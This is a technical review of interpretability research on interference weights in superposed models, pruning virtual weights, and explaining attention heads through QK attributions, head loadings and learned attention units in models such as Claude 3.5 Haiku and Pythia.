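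Chris Olah called this "weight superposition" in a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023). The note considers two layers that are both in superposition, joined by a weight matrix. An intended weight w from feature i to feature j then leaks into the observed weight from feature k to feature l. The size of the leak depends on the overlaps at both ends:

leak = w × (overlap of i and k) × (overlap of j and l)

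If both overlaps are −0.5, an intended weight of 1 adds 0.25 to the weight between k and l, even if the model has no use for that connection. Olah noted that these unintended additions can sometimes help, whereas interference between features always seemed harmful.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) later found in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that interference between features can also help. They trained a small network to compress and reconstruct lists of which common words occur in a passage of Wikipedia. The network gave words that often occur together overlapping directions, so that "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas". This was most common when the network had few dimensions or when training penalised large weights. An overlap between two features is therefore not enough to show that the weight between them is interference.

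### Anthropic's toy model and its two definitions

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied small networks whose intended connections they had chosen themselves. In the more realistic version, the network has to reproduce

y = ReLU(Ax + v)

Here x holds 128 input features, v is a constant offset of −0.1, and the matrix A holds the intended weights. The features form eight blocks of 16. About a tenth of the possible connections inside each block exist, and none exist between blocks, so only about 205 of the 16,384 entries in A are nonzero. The network must do this through 16 dimensions:

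h = W_down x

y′ = ReLU(W_up h + b)

The product U = W_up W_down is the table of virtual weights, which the researchers could compare with A. They distinguish two definitions of interference:

- The ideal-weight definition splits every observed weight into an ideal weight, which the model would have without compression, and an interference part, which is the difference.
- The loss definition sets one weight to zero and measures the change in the model's loss. If the loss rises, the weight is a working weight. If the loss falls or stays the same, the weight is interference.

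Suppose the ideal weight is 1 and the observed weight is 0.7. Under the ideal-weight definition, the interference is −0.3. Under the loss definition, the whole weight counts as working if removing it makes the predictions worse. The definitions can also disagree about a weight whose ideal value is 0 but which slightly improves the predictions. Nobody knows the ideal weights of a language model, so the loss definition is easier to apply there.

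In a simpler toy model, each of 100 features connects only to itself through 20 dimensions. When Olah and colleagues trained a second copy from a different random start, the working weights in the two copies matched, but the interference weights were unrelated. Training a model twice could therefore help to distinguish working weights from interference, though it takes twice the compute. In the more realistic version, the two kinds of weights overlapped in size, so no size threshold could separate them.

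The researchers also tested four scores that take little compute against the loss definition: raw size, ERA, TWERA and how often the two features are active together. The scores were much more promising for finding the working weights that matter most than for finding all of them. The researchers describe all their results as preliminary and ask readers to have low confidence in them.

### Rewriting a one-layer language model

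*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) looked for the same effect in a transformer trained on real text, about 98 million tokens of English and computer code. The model has one attention layer with four heads, one MLP layer, a residual stream of 256 dimensions and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. It has no normalisation, so every path between its nonlinear steps is a fixed product of matrices.

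The researchers trained a transcoder with 4,096 features to imitate the MLP layer. They then multiplied out all the paths between tokens, positions in the text, transcoder features and output logits. This gave six families of virtual weights.

| Family | What each weight connects | Number of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens → logits | The current token or position to a possible next token | 21.0 million |
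| Tokens → features | The current token or position to a transcoder feature | 21.0 million |
| Features → logits | A transcoder feature to a possible next token | 16.8 million |
| Tokens → OV → logits | A token or position that a head attends to, to a possible next token | 83.9 million |
| Tokens → OV → features | A token or position that a head attends to, to a transcoder feature | 83.9 million |
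| QK | A pair of tokens or positions to a head's attention score | 104.9 million |

The rewritten model has about 331 million weights, compared with the original's 2.9 million parameters, because each pair of units has its own weight instead of sharing the residual stream. The two models give identical outputs when the researchers add back the transcoder's error at each position.

The main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". After the token "IN", the model correctly predicts "E", although none of its three main paths ranks "E" highest. The direct path from the current token and position most strongly promotes "Mrs", the attention path promotes "ely", and the MLP path promotes "ATION". But all three paths give "E" a fairly high score, so "E" has the highest total when the model adds the scores.

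The largest tokens → logits weight from "IN" promotes "utions". In the training set, "utions" never follows "IN", so this weight can only take probability away from the right answer. If training could set each virtual weight separately, it would not favor one this large. As far as the researchers know, this is the first time anyone has identified an interference weight in a trained transformer by measuring its effect on the training loss.

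### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues use two scores. Effectiveness measures how much a weight changes the model's output probabilities, whether for better or worse. Write a for the list of amounts that the weight adds to each logit, and p for the output probabilities. Then

effectiveness = ½ E[Var_p(a)]

In the variance, a is a random quantity that takes each token's value with that token's probability, and E averages over the text. The result approximates the KL divergence between the model's outputs with and without the weight. KL divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and here it is in nats, the same unit as the model's loss. If the loss rises by 0.01 nats, the typical probability the model gives the right token falls by about 1%.

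If a weight adds c to only one logit, and that logit's token has probability p, the weight's score at that position is ½ c² p(1 − p). Adding 1 to the logit of a token with probability 0.5 gives a score of 0.125 nats. Adding 1 when the probability is 0.001 gives about 0.0005 nats, so the weight hardly affects the output when other paths have already made its target very unlikely. Positions where the source is inactive count as zero.

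Helpfulness is the average change in the loss when the researchers remove the weight. For the same kind of weight, the change at one position is

ln(1 − p(1 − e^(−c))) + c if the target is the right token

ln(1 − p(1 − e^(−c))) if it is not

| Probability of the target | Effectiveness of a push of 1 | Loss change on removal, target right | Loss change on removal, target wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | +0.62 | −0.38 |
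| 0.001 | 0.0005 | +1.00 | −0.0006 |

When the model gives the target a probability of 0.5, the weight helps on average if the target is right more than 38% of the time. If the target is right exactly half the time, as the model predicts, the weight's average helpfulness is 0.12, close to its effectiveness. In general, effectiveness approximates the helpfulness a weight would have if the model's probabilities were exactly right, so a weight can be harmful only where those probabilities are wrong. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is a clear example, because the model gives "utions" a small probability when its true frequency is zero.

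A weight into a transcoder feature affects the logits only through that feature. To score such a weight, the researchers recalculate the feature's activation without it and then work out the effect on the logits. Removing a weight that keeps a feature inactive may activate the feature, so effectiveness can detect suppression, which ERA and TWERA miss. Otherwise, effectiveness gives results similar to a version of ERA.

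Helpfulness is closer than effectiveness to what a reader wants to know, but it takes much more computation. A typical weight helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so Turner and colleagues needed about a billion tokens to estimate the average for each sampled weight. They could calculate effectiveness for all 331 million weights in one pass over about 537 million tokens.

### What the scores show about individual weights

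The weight from "IN" to "utions" is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness instead of size puts "T" first and "E" second, and both often follow "IN" in all-caps words.

A weight's size is sometimes a good guide to whether it helps. One feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights promote the bytes that begin Chinese characters. These weights are helpful, and sorting by effectiveness instead of size hardly changes the list. Another feature responds to word endings in French and other European languages, but its largest weights promote Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moves the Arabic tokens down, although some harmful weights remain among the helpful ones.

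A third feature shows why even a correct list of large weights can mislead. It is active on line breaks in blocks of code, but its largest positive weights come from positions in the text. Position also reaches the feature through attention, and when one of these two inputs rises by 1, the other falls by about 0.99, so their sum is nearly constant. The weights with the most effect are mostly negative and come from other whitespace tokens. Attention brings similar evidence of code to line breaks and other whitespace, and the negative weights stop the feature from activating on the other whitespace.

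To find out how common these patterns are, the researchers estimated the helpfulness of 1,111 weights from all six families. The least effective weights had almost no effect on the loss, moderately effective ones were a mix of helpful and harmful, and the most effective were all helpful. In every family, the most effective helpful weight had an effectiveness score at least ten times as high as any harmful one. A high score is therefore good evidence that a connection is useful, but the scores range continuously over ten orders of magnitude, so there is no natural threshold.

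### How many weights can go

Turner and colleagues then removed weights from the whole model, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text.

| Weights removed | Weights left | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 nats |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.01 nats |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.07 nats |

The complete model's loss is 3.38 nats, so most of the weights contribute very little. Removing the smallest weights first did far worse at every level. But with only 1% of the weights left, about as many as the original model has parameters, performance was much worse.

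The percentages make the result look better than it is. *SCALAR* (2025), a benchmark of how sparsely features connect, warns that adding inactive features makes the share of connections in use look smaller. Absolute counts can also mislead, because they favour small sets of densely connected features. But the absolute count matters more to someone who has to read the circuit, and 50 million connections is far too many for a one-layer model.

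The results for helpfulness are similar. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive mean helpfulness, which would be about 158 million weights in the whole model. Many of these help so little that removing them would hardly matter. The researchers estimate that 2.43% of the weights hold 90% of the total positive helpfulness, and 13.6% hold 99%. The 2.43% figure rests on only about 190 weights in the sample, but it suggests that a small minority of weights accounts for most of the positive helpfulness.

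### The filter and the choice of units

Turner and colleagues conclude that better filters will not lead to a much sparser model. Roughly half of the weights are helpful, and filtering by effectiveness already removes most of those that hardly matter, so they suspect no other ranking would do much better. They think different units are more promising, because several of their transcoder's features have more than one meaning, and the four attention heads probably do too.

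The choice of units could affect how many weights are needed. Suppose 100 tokens end French words and 100 tokens begin them, and any of the first group can come before any of the second. With tokens as units, the model needs 10,000 weights to represent this. All of them are helpful, so no filter should remove them. With a single unit for "a French word has just ended", 200 weights would be enough.

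The published figures suggest that the effectiveness filter could be improved. In the sample of 7,765 weights, the helpful weights add up to 1.44 × 10⁻⁴ nats and the harmful ones to 1.12 × 10⁻⁵. A filter that kept only the 2.43% of weights that provide 90% of the benefit would lose 1.44 × 10⁻⁵ nats of benefit but remove all of the harm, for a net loss of 3.2 × 10⁻⁶. Scaled up from the sample to all 331 million weights, the net loss is about 0.14 nats. The effectiveness filter needed 15% of the weights to keep the loss at 0.07 nats.

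This calculation assumes that the effects of removing weights add up, which is only roughly true. Under this assumption, all the weights together would improve the loss by 5.7 nats, but the model's loss is 4.9 nats better than uniform guessing. Scores for single weights also can't account for weights that compensate for one another, as the two position inputs to the line-break feature do. Removing one of these inputs would upset the balance, but removing both would change little more than a constant.

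*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya et al., 2026) avoids this problem by removing many weights together. The method gives every weight a score. At each training step, it chooses at random how many weights to keep, shrinks the lower-scoring weights towards zero, and adjusts the scores to reduce the loss. After thousands of steps, the scores give a ranking that takes combinations of weights into account.

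They tested the method on a version of the toy model with 128 features, in which they had to hold W_down fixed to reproduce the original behaviour. The learned ranking did far better than ranking by raw size, ERA, TWERA or coactivation. Removing some of the interference weights even lowered the network's loss. This is direct evidence that a better filter can make a large difference, but it comes only from a network with 16,384 virtual weights and a known set of intended connections. The obvious next experiment is to learn such a ranking for the one-layer language model.

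Turner and colleagues haven't shown that filters are close to their limit, but they are probably right that the units need to change. Even the hypothetical filter above would leave about 8 million weights, nearly three times the original model's parameter count. A reader could make sense of that many only if the weights formed simple patterns, and whether they do depends on the units.

### Removing connections during training

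Another option is to train the transcoder so that it has few connections in the first place. Drori (2025), in *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders*, did this for Pythia-70M, a language model with six layers. The method trains a cross-layer transcoder together with sparse autoencoders for the attention outputs, and it learns a mask M for each table of virtual weights V. Each entry of the mask is 1 or 0, so a connection is either present on every input or absent on every input. Drori calculates the features in each layer from those in earlier layers:

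F_later = σ( Σ (M ⊙ V) F_earlier )

Here σ is the transcoder's activation function, ⊙ multiplies the tables entry by entry, and the sum runs over all earlier sets of features. Training penalises mask entries that are 1, as well as errors in the reconstructed MLP and attention outputs. It also runs the transcoder without the mask and penalises differences between the masked and unmasked versions. Without this last penalty, the masked version might learn a different way to produce the same outputs.

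The mask has an advantage over coactivation scores because it can keep a negative weight that always silences its target. It should also remove large weights between features that are never active together.

Reconstruction improved as Drori allowed more connections, but it remained poor even without a limit, because errors in early layers affected later ones. Many features were never active. This also happened in transcoders trained in the standard way, but the mask made the problem worse.

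Drori examined features from a run in which the median feature had about 100 incoming connections. Many connections made sense. For example, a feature for the education sections of biographies ultimately received input from features for words such as "university" and "faculty". Others were harder to justify, such as a strong connection from a feature for prefixes like "multi-" and "twin-" to a feature for two or three of an object, as in "three apples". Drori did not compare these connections with the largest virtual weights of an ordinary transcoder, and doubts that they are much more informative than those weights.

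One feature, active on capitalised words after "of", supports the argument for better units. It kept 169 incoming connections, most of them from features for "of" in different contexts. These are probably working connections, so a stricter mask would damage the circuit. A single "of" feature would make the circuit much simpler. But a model may use both broad features, such as "animal", and narrow ones, such as "elephant". A transcoder that contains both risks counting the same information twice, so this problem may be hard to avoid.

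Memory is another obstacle, because the masks need an entry for every pair of connected features. Drori suggests using coactivation to choose about 1,000 candidate connections for each feature and learning masks only for those. This would save much of the memory, but it would again miss connections through which one feature suppresses another.

A more drastic approach is to train the language model itself with mostly zero weights, as in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025).

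### What carries over to large models

The argument that unwanted connections are unavoidable applies to any model with more features than dimensions. Ameisen and colleagues also found some direct evidence in a larger model. They took 1,000 features from the 18-layer model and checked their connections on about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest positive weights, beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion connected features that were never active together. This suggests interference but doesn't prove it, because some of these weights may matter on rarer text. Large negative weights between such features are weaker evidence, because they may be suppressing their targets.

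The percentages from the one-layer study should not be applied to large models. That model was still improving when training stopped, and because it has only one MLP layer, its virtual weights include no connections from one transcoder feature to another. Such connections make up most of the addition circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a deeper model, each such connection also affects the output through many later layers, which makes its effectiveness harder to estimate. Replacing features with other units, such as components found by splitting the weight matrices, would not avoid interference, because those units also communicate through the residual stream.

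No one can compute helpfulness for the trillions of connections in a large model's transcoder either. But a researcher who proposes a circuit with 50 connections could test each one by subtracting the source's contribution from the target's input and measuring the change in loss. Olah and colleagues suggest using such small samples to check scores that take less compute, which would show whether ERA or TWERA can be trusted in that model. For weights that lead directly to the logits, effectiveness is also practical to calculate for a chosen set of features.

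Both scores average over ordinary text. This matters for claims about safety because a weight that determines how the model responds to a rare kind of attack may have almost no effect on the average loss. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a model fail. They think researchers can probably ignore interference weights when studying alignment, but they are not fully convinced. Until someone tests this, a circuit with its interference weights removed supports claims only about the kind of text used to identify those weights. Claims about attacks would require the complete set of weights, or scores calculated on attacks.

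Attention is the least certain part of this work. QK weights make up almost a third of the one-layer model's virtual weights, and their effectiveness scores assume that a change in attention never switches a transcoder feature on or off. Drori's method takes its attention patterns from the original model, so it doesn't explain them.

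## Explaining where attention looks

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". In the attribution graph, a strong edge runs directly from "Sally" features at that word's position to the output "Sally", which means attention heads copied the name. The graph doesn't show why they attended to "Sally" and not to "visiting" or "sad".

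The graph for a multiple-choice question has the same gap. The question is when World War II ended, the options are (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and the model answers "B". The graph shows an edge from "B" features to the output "B", but not how the model chose between the options. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) uses both prompts to illustrate how graphs leave out the most important step when they freeze attention.

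### Reading a head from its weights

One way to study an attention head without any input is to use the token tables that Elhage and colleagues calculated for one-layer models. The QK table gives the attention score for each pair of tokens, and the OV table gives how much attending to one token raises the logit of another.

Because the tables are too large to read, the researchers summarised them by their eigenvalues. An eigenvector of a matrix W is a vector v that W only rescales, so that Wv = λv, and the number λ is its eigenvalue. In an OV table, a positive eigenvalue means that some mixture of tokens raises the logits of the same mixture, which is a sign of copying. For a QK circuit,

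vᵀ W_QK v = λ ‖v‖²

so a positive eigenvalue means that a position containing v tends to attend to other positions containing v, which is a sign of matching. A head in GPT-2 small works in 64 dimensions, so its OV table has at most 64 nonzero eigenvalues.

The summary can be wrong about individual tokens. Suppose an OV table covers only two words:

| | Effect on the logit of "cat" | Effect on the logit of "dog" |
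|---|---|---|
| Attending to "cat" | −1 | 3 |
| Attending to "dog" | −2 | 4 |

The eigenvalues are 1 and 2, both positive, yet attending to "cat" makes "cat" less likely. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal entries, here −1 + 4 = 3, so they measure whether the head copies on average.

In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues gave a much fuller account of one head in GPT-2 small. If earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, this head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the word's logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", it can stop the model from repeating "love". Evidence from both the QK and OV weights supports this account, which explained 76.9% of the head's effect on ordinary web text. Earlier studies of narrow tasks had found that the same head made the correct answer less likely, but did not explain why.

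*Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) applied OV tables to whole models. Its method, MAPS, starts from word pairs that share a relation, such as a country and its capital. For each pair, it checks whether the second word is among the top tokens (usually 10 or 25) in the first word's row of a head's OV table. A head counts as implementing the relation if this is true of at least 15% of the pairs. Elhelo and Geva tested 20 relations in six models.

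The scores were often good predictors of what heads do on real prompts. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between a head's score and its actual output was 0.85 for countries and capitals, but only 0.46 for products and the companies that make them. For a word and its last letter, it was 0.67 when the head could attend only to that word and 0.36 when it could attend to the whole prompt.

Elhelo and Geva also removed the heads in Pythia 12B with the highest scores for countries and capitals, which reduced accuracy on that task from 97% to zero. Removing random heads left it at 95%, and accuracy on other tasks hardly changed. Since they removed up to 150 heads at a time, the result supports a claim about the group but not about each head in it.

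A fixed list of relations can miss much of what a head does, so MAPS also selects the 30 tokens that each head amplifies most, along with the top five outputs for each token. GPT-4o described a pattern in these lists for 62% of the heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B. In 80% of cases, human judges agreed with GPT-4o about whether a pattern existed. The 62% figure doesn't measure how much of each head's behavior the descriptions cover. Each description is based on 150 of the roughly 2.5 billion entries in a table, so it covers far less of a head than the account of copy suppression does.

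MAPS also leaves out the QK circuit. An OV table may show that a head turns "France" into "Paris", but not when the head attends to "France".

Two later approaches replace the tokens. The forum post *attention feature tables in gemma 2 residual streams* uses about 16,000 features from a sparse autoencoder to study QK and OV circuits halfway through Gemma 2. Features suit middle layers better than tokens do, because a position there contains much more than its own token. But a table over all pairs of features would still have over 250 million entries, many of them probably interference. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, look for a few interpretable directions in each head's QK space by comparing how queries and keys vary together in contrasting sets of examples. They found interpretable components for the meaning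 of words and for binding, which means keeping track of which items belong together. The method requires running the model on chosen inputs, so it loses some of the independence from data that made tables attractive.

### Why the weights do not settle the pattern

Even a perfect QK table gives only scores, and a head's attention depends on how those scores compare. The softmax function gives position j the share

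A_j = e^(s_j) / Σ_k e^(s_k)

where s_j is its score. If two positions score 4 and 2, their shares are 0.88 and 0.12. If another word in the second position scores 6, the first position's share falls to 0.12, although its own score and all the weights are the same. Many weak rivals can have a similar effect. Against 1,000 positions that score 0, a position that scores 4 gets only about 5% of the attention.

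A head can also use this competition to follow a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, and otherwise to B", just by giving A a higher score than B. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) studied one pair of positions at a time, and they point out that this method can't reveal such rules. They don't know how often heads use them.

Many current models use rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its place in the text. The attention score then depends on the distance between the two tokens as well as on their contents. Suppose a query and key have just two dimensions, point in the same direction and score 4 before any rotation. If each token of distance adds 30 degrees, the score is 2 at a distance of two tokens, 0 at three and −4 at six. Real heads combine many such rotations at different speeds. Because the score changes with distance,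 their QK circuits need a separate table for each distance.

In deeper models, earlier heads also change what later heads read. Luger and colleagues found a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that, in a text about a trip to Zambia, attends from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh". A table of tokens would not explain this, because it depends on what an earlier head wrote. The earlier head attended from that "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and wrote features for Zambia at the position of "a". The later head's key weights read those features. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to the "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

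Finally, a single head may be the wrong unit to study, because several heads might share one behaviour, just as several neurons can share one feature. Anthropic researchers built a toy example in which two heads implement five attention behaviours, but it is less clear how often this happens in language models.

### Breaking a score into pairs of features

Kamath and colleagues explain attention on a single prompt with QK attributions. They first use sparse autoencoders to write the residual stream at each position as a sum of features, plus a bias and an error. A head's score is linear in the query position and in the key position, so it splits into a sum over pairs:

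s_ij = Σ_a Σ_b f_a g_b (v_aᵀ W_QK v_b) + terms for biases and errors

Here f_a is the activation of feature a at the query position i, g_b is the activation of feature b at the key position j, and v_a and v_b are the features' vectors. The sum is exact, though the error terms can be large. If the layer normalises its input, the researchers first approximate that step as linear.

Each term in the sum multiplies a local part, the activations of two features on the prompt, by a fixed part, their QK weight. If the activations are 2 and 2.5 and the weight is 0.5, the pair adds 2 × 2.5 × 0.5 = 2.5 to the score. On another prompt the activations may differ, but the weight stays at 0.5, apart from the effects of position and normalisation. This weight is a virtual weight between a query feature and a key feature, so QK attributions relate to a table of QK weights as the edges of an attribution graph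 relate to a table of virtual weights.

Several pairs usually contribute at once. Claude completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary" with "Sue". On the query side, features for "Mary" interact with key features for "the token after Mary", while features for names of aunts and uncles interact with similar features on the key side. The cross terms are weak. With invented numbers, the pattern looks like this:

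| | Key: token after "Mary" | Key: name of an aunt or uncle |
|---|---|---|
| Query: "Mary" | 2.5 | 0 |
| Query: name of an aunt or uncle | 0 | 1.5 |

A head that compared queries and keys along only one direction could not produce this table. Each entry would be the product of a number for its row and a number for its column, so if both diagonal entries were nonzero, the other two would be too. The head must therefore use at least two directions. Kamath and colleagues found several more interactions in this example.

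The query-side bias can also be informative. On this prompt, it interacts with key features for names in general, which suggests that these heads tend to attend to names whatever the current word is. A key-side bias is less useful because, in a simple head without rotary encoding or normalisation, it adds the same amount to every position's score, and softmax cancels it out.

QK attributions explain a score, not the attention pattern. Kamath and colleagues can list the attributions for every position, including negative ones, but they have no automatic way to find the rivals that matter. It would help to compare two positions directly. The ratio of their shares depends only on the difference between their scores:

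ln(A_j / A_k) = s_j − s_k

Subtracting the attributions for "1776" from those for "1945" would show which pairs of features make a head attend more to "1945" than to "1776".

### Finding the heads behind an edge

A model has many heads, and most of them may be irrelevant to a given edge in the graph. Kamath and colleagues therefore calculate a head loading, which is the amount that each head contributes to the edge. For a source feature s and a target feature t in the next layer, the loading of head h is

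a_s a_t (v_tᵀ W_OV^h v_s) × A_h

where a_s and a_t are the features' activations and A_h is the share of attention that the target's position gives to the source's. If the activations are 2 and 1, and two heads both have an OV weight of 1.5 but give the source attention shares of 0.8 and 0.1, their loadings are 2.4 and 0.3. The researcher would then examine the first head's QK attributions.

This calculation works only if no edge passes through more than one attention layer. In a graph built with ordinary or cross-layer transcoders, an edge can span many layers, and its effect can take many paths, each through a different chain of heads. With 12 heads per layer, a path has 13 options at each layer, because it can go through any head or stay in the residual stream. Across ten layers, that makes about 138 billion paths, before counting the positions a path can visit.

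Kamath and colleagues cut the paths by placing features at every layer. They considered three ways to do this:

- Multitoken transcoders replace attention layers. In the version described on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, each feature has its own weighted mix of the original heads' attention patterns.
- Sparse autoencoders on the attention outputs add nodes between the transcoder features.
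- Sparse autoencoders on the residual stream replace the transcoder features and connect each layer only to the next.

They chose residual-stream autoencoders because the other two options accumulated errors across layers until error nodes dominated the graphs. But without transcoders, the edges through MLP layers are no longer linear, so they may be hard to interpret or hold only very close to the prompt's original activations. A graph that explains attention this way therefore explains the MLP layers less well than one built with transcoders.

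### Induction, opposites and multiple choice

Predicting "Sally" after a repeated "Aunt" is an example of induction, in which a model predicts B after A when B followed A earlier in the text. An induction head attends from the second A to the B after the first one. Kamath and colleagues traced this in two stages.

At the first "Sally", a group of heads attends to the previous word and activates a "last token was Aunt" feature. Their attention scores come mostly from query features for first names and key features for titles that precede names, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.". At the second "Aunt", other heads attend back to "Sally" and copy it. Their scores come partly from a general match to any name and partly from a more specific match to names of aunts and uncles.

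To test the second stage, the researchers selected the heads with high loadings, about 3 to 10% of the model's heads. They removed the aunt-and-uncle name features at "Sally" only from the input to these heads' QK circuits. Claude stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted typical names for an aunt. Because the OV circuits still received their normal input, the experiment shows that these features affect where the heads attend, separately from what they copy.

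When the researchers froze attention in the other heads, they got the same effect with fewer than half as many heads. This suggests that some heads act as backups, which would make it hard to say how many take part on an ordinary run. The researchers didn't examine position, so their results don't show which name the model would copy if the text mentioned two aunts.

In the French antonym example, Claude completes "Le contraire de "petit" est "" with "grand". The original graph showed features for "small" activating features for "large", but not what caused the reversal. Using head loadings, the researchers traced the reversal to a limited set of heads. These heads' attention depends partly on features for "opposite" on the query side and features for adjectives on the key side. When the researchers inhibited the "opposite" features, Claude began to predict "petit" itself and synonyms such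 as "peu" and "faible". Inhibiting the adjective features had a similar but smaller effect.

On the question about World War II, the important heads attend to positions with "correct answer" features. A query-side bias makes them do this all the time, and they do it more strongly when other features indicate that a multiple-choice answer is due. The researchers tested this by weakening the "correct answer" features on option B and adding them to option A or C, which shifted the model's answer. QK attributions explain why the heads attend to these positions, but the explanation is incomplete because error nodes hid most of the process that marks "1945" as correct.

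### Heads that check for agreement

Claude answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues expected the model to recall the colour of a banana and compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

Two sets of heads attend from the colour to "banana". Concordance heads have high scores when the colour fits the object, and discordance heads have high scores when it doesn't. The pair "banana" and "yellow" therefore raises the scores of the concordance heads and lowers those of the discordance heads, while "banana" and "red" does the reverse. The OV circuits of the concordance heads then turn information about the banana into a "plausible properties of things" feature, while those of the discordance heads turn similar information into a "discordant statements" feature. An ordinary attribution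 graph would show similar inputs leading to opposite results without showing why.

On the yellow-banana prompt, the researchers strengthened a "red" feature and weakened a "yellow" one, but only in the query input to these heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No". Scaling the output of even one of these heads could also flip the answer. Turning "No" into "Yes" through concordance heads took larger changes than turning "Yes" into "No" through discordance heads. One possible reason is that several concordance heads check different aspects of a statement and "Yes" requires all of them to match, whereas a single mismatch may be enough for "No".

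The same heads also distinguish "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". A feature at "23" for numbers separated by intervals of 5 interacts with features for "5" or "6", and the signs of these interactions match those in the banana example. Again, the model doesn't seem to work out the sum and then compare it with "23".

This case provides better evidence of a general role than the others do. The heads behave consistently on two very different kinds of question, and their weights also support this role. The eigenvalues of W_QK are mostly positive for the concordance heads and mostly negative for the discordance heads. This result doesn't depend on the prompts or the choice of features. But eigenvalues cannot show which properties a head can compare. Two kinds of question are also far too few to support a claim about every factual statement, and the authors call their conclusion preliminary.

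For the other heads, the interventions show only that certain features guided attention on the prompts studied. Kamath and colleagues warn that they named the heads for their roles on these prompts and expect most heads to do other things on other prompts.

### The same heads on ordinary text

Luger and colleagues tested this expectation with HeadVis, a tool that shows where a head attends across a large sample of text. They looked at several heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku, including two that earlier work had studied for a single task.

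One of the two heads helps the model track the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. On ordinary text, the same head also connects the parts of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". The researchers plotted the head's queries, keys and outputs along the directions in which they vary most, and the three behaviours formed separate clusters. These behaviours account for most of the examples they saw.

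When the researchers tried each year from 1000 to 1999 in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986. This limit was not visible in the examples or in the QK attributions for individual years. The attributions fitted a plausible but broader rule covering all of these years, which the tokenizer splits in the same way.

The other head answers multiple-choice questions, but none of its strongest examples on ordinary text contain one. It attends to whatever is marked in the text as relevant to the next words, for instance when the model must name a sentiment or the next speaker in a dialogue. Its OV circuit always copies, and the variety in its behavior comes from its QK circuit.

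Different sets of features are active in each of these cases, so the head could have one general role or many separate ones. The weights suggest a general role. "Correct answer" features and other markers of relevant content point in nearly unrelated directions in the residual stream, but the head's key weights map them to similar directions. Weights are useful here because these features are never active on the same prompt. Luger and colleagues lean towards a single role but are not convinced, partly because they cannot describe it precisely enough to test it on new examples.

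Part of the head that attended from "Ivory" to "a" can be described precisely. The researchers wrote 185 sentences of the form "{five cities} are all cities in {country}", each with one foreign city. In 98% of them, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

Its weights show why. After the researchers subtracted the averages, a country's query vector had a mean cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and 0.01 with the keys of foreign cities. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities are slightly similar (0.17), so the head's weights reverse the relation. This is close to a global claim, with a stated domain, a mechanism and a success rate. But it covers only part of the head's behaviour. Many of the head's examples in ordinary text don't involve places, and others involve places from a single region with no odd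 one out.

Induction heads were easier to describe. One links rhymes by attending from "gleam" at the end of a line to the line break after "dream". Its query features represent the sound at the end of the line, and its key features represent a line break after a similar sound. The OV circuit then copies the line break, as it would in literal induction. Heads that match words across languages or match "aunt" with "uncle" can be described the same way, with only the features in the QK circuit changed.

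### Learning units other than heads

If one head can have several unrelated behaviours, and several heads can share one behaviour, it would help to replace heads with better units. One idea is to train the features so that few of them interact through the QK circuit. Kamath and colleagues mention earlier work in which researchers trained sparse autoencoders together with a mask over pairs of query and key features, and penalised every pair the mask kept. This is the attention counterpart of learning a mask for virtual weights.

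He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, replaced the heads themselves. Their low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa) imitates an attention layer with thousands of small heads, only a few of which are active at each position. Each Lorsa head reads one direction of the residual stream and writes one direction. Its activation at position i is

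z_i = Σ_j A_ij (w_v · x_j)

and it adds z_i times a fixed output vector to the residual stream. Since the activation is a sum over earlier positions, a reader can see how much each word contributed to it. Training minimises the difference between Lorsa's output and that of the original layer.

| | Pythia-160M | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
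| Lorsa heads active per token | 64 | 128 |
| Separate Lorsa QK circuits per layer | 96 | 256 |
| Parameters per layer, original and Lorsa | 2.25 million and 18 million | 64 million and 512 million |

Lorsa simplifies what a head copies much more than where it attends. Each QK circuit has as many dimensions as one in the original model, and 64 or 128 Lorsa heads share it. Performance dropped sharply when He and colleagues tried smaller QK circuits. They suspect attention compares several properties at once, which fits the "Aunt Mary Sue" example. Heads that share a QK circuit often have related functions, but some groups show no clear connection, so a reader can't assume each head's attention has a separate explanation.

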